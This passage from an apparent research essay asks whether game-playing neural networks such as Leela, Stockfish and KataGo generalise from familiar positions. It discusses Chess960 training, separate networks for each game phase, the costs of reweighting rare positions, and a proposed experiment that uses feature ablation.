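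A participant in the 2018 forum discussion *An appeal for a test cycle of training Leela using chess960* argued that training on Chess960's varied starting positions might force the network to learn more general ideas. There is little evidence that anyone tested this properly. Nay Lin Tun, in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, recalls that one training run briefly used an opening book with a few Chess960 positions, and that the developers dropped the book because it brought no improvement. This is a recollection in a forum post, and a few positions in a book could hardly change the overall mix of training positions.

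Birchfield (2020), in *Chess engines that are tuned/trained to chess960*, wrote that the engines Ethereal and Dragon trained on Chess960, but Leela and Stockfish did not. Another participant replied that developers had tuned parts of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation on Chess960 games. The announcement of Stockfish 14 reports a gain of about 90 Elo in Chess960 at short time controls but does not attribute the gain to training data.

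In another forum thread, *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, a participant expected any benefit to come early in the game, because later positions look much like those in standard chess. In the tournament by Mészáros and colleagues, Stockfish played the first ten Chess960 moves for each side, and the results suggest the benefit could last longer.

### Separate evaluators for each phase

Some programs use different evaluators at different stages of the game instead of changing the mix of training positions. Buro's Othello program fitted separate weights for different numbers of discs. Stockfish's evaluation network has a shared first layer followed by eight small sub-networks, and the number of pieces on the board determines which sub-network it uses.

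In *Checkmating One, by Using Many* (2024), Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues trained three complete chess networks, one each for the opening, middlegame and endgame. The training data came from more than a million games between players rated at least 2200. A fixed rule from Lichess assigned each position to a phase, taking into account the number of pieces and how many remained on the back rank. With search, the three networks together were on average 122 Elo stronger than one network trained on all the positions. The table gives each network's error on test positions from each phase.

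| Network | Opening | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all phases | 0.927 | 1.504 | 1.352 |
| Opening only | 0.917 | 2.403 | 3.243 |
| Middlegame only | 1.606 | 1.437 | 1.549 |
| Endgame only | 2.010 | 1.661 | 1.259 |

Each specialist was the most accurate in its own phase and much worse elsewhere. The opening network's large error in endgames shows that much of what it learned applies only to openings. This does little harm in the full program, because another network normally evaluates endgames. The method therefore confines phase-specific features to one phase instead of removing them.

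This can correct some phase features, such as the earlier one that overrates a central king in a long game with both queens on the board. The program can avoid that mistake if it switches to its endgame network based on the pieces left, but not if it switches by move number. Helfenstein and colleagues found that three phases based on the Lichess rule worked better than three based on the move number. But a feature such as "king on g1" can still be spurious within the middlegame, and using a separate network for that phase doesn't make the network less likely to learn it.

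The opening network added little or nothing to playing strength when it was the only specialist used alongside the general network. The researchers think it probably overfitted particular openings because its training positions were less varied. A specialist can therefore depend more on familiar positions, because it is trained on fewer kinds of position.

Part of the overall gain may come from having three networks, which together have three times as many parameters. In another version, each network trained on the whole dataset but gave its own phase more weight. The gain grew with specialization, from 23 Elo at four times the weight to 56 at ten times. This could mean that features from one phase interfere with another, or that each network had more capacity for its own phase. Testing a single network three times as large would help to distinguish these explanations.

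### The costs of changing the mix

If the total amount of training stays the same, training more on rare positions means training less on common ones. In an extreme example, KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network fine-tuned for a few months on varied 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had misjudged. KataGo's developers consider it one of their strongest networks for 9×9, but they warn that it will no longer evaluate other board sizes accurately.

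Dividing the data among specialist networks has a similar drawback. When Helfenstein and colleagues trained on half as many games, their three specialists went from 117 Elo stronger than the single network to 110 Elo weaker. In self-play from random weights, specialists trained only on their own phases also finished about 100 Elo behind the single network, while specialists that first learned from all phases finished more than 100 Elo ahead of it.

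Giving rare positions more weight avoids discarding data but makes training noisier. If rare positions make up 10% of a dataset and we weight them to count for half of the total, each has nine times the weight of a common position. For estimating an average, a weighted sample provides about as much information as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² equally weighted examples, where *w* is the weight of each position. In this case, ten million weighted positions are equivalent to about 3.6 million equally weighted ones, or 36% as many.

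Unusual positions also have to be instructive. On a board with randomly placed pieces, the best move is often to take an undefended queen, which a network can learn without improving its judgment of normal positions. Balanced positions where principles matter are more likely to come from sensible play that begins at a Chess960 start or after random moves in a real game. Even useful training positions may cover too narrow a range. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new kinds of encirclement after it had trained against earlier ones.

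### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would change only the frequency of positions and keep the rules, the number of games and the style of play the same. Researchers could easily start with Othello by generating two sets of 20 million random games. One six-ply opening would begin half of the games in one set and its usual share in the other. Training another model on 112,000 random games would show how much of the difference that Vafa and colleagues found comes from the amount of data.

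A suitable chess experiment would train two networks, one on data where opening A is common and opening B is absent, and the other on the reverse. Researchers would have to remove every position from the withheld opening, including those that other move orders reach. They could do the same with two material balances, such as queen against two rooks and rook against bishop and knight. Stockfish's estimates would be better training targets than game results, because researchers could then remove the withheld positions without removing whole games.

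The effect of familiarity would be

½ [(acc₁(A) − acc₂(A)) + (acc₂(B) − acc₁(B))],

where acc₁(A) is the share of good moves that network 1 finds in positions from A, without search. Both differences compare two networks on the same positions, so it doesn't matter if A is harder than B. To compare common and rare positions within one network, researchers would still have to match them for difficulty. They could match the number of good moves, the gap between the best move and the next, the depth at which an engine finds the best move, and whether the player is in check. Training each network several times from different random weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

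The last step is to apply the ablation test proposed earlier to features in network 1 that are active in A and weak or missing in network 2. The table shows how network 1's accuracy should change.

| Feature switched off | Familiar opening A | Withheld opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup feature that is active only in A | Falls | Unchanged |
| Spurious feature that is also active in B | Falls | Rises |
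| Sound principle | Falls | Falls |

The control would be switching off randomly chosen features of similar strength. If familiarity has a clear effect but switching off features never raises accuracy in B, network 1 more likely lacks something it needed to learn from B.
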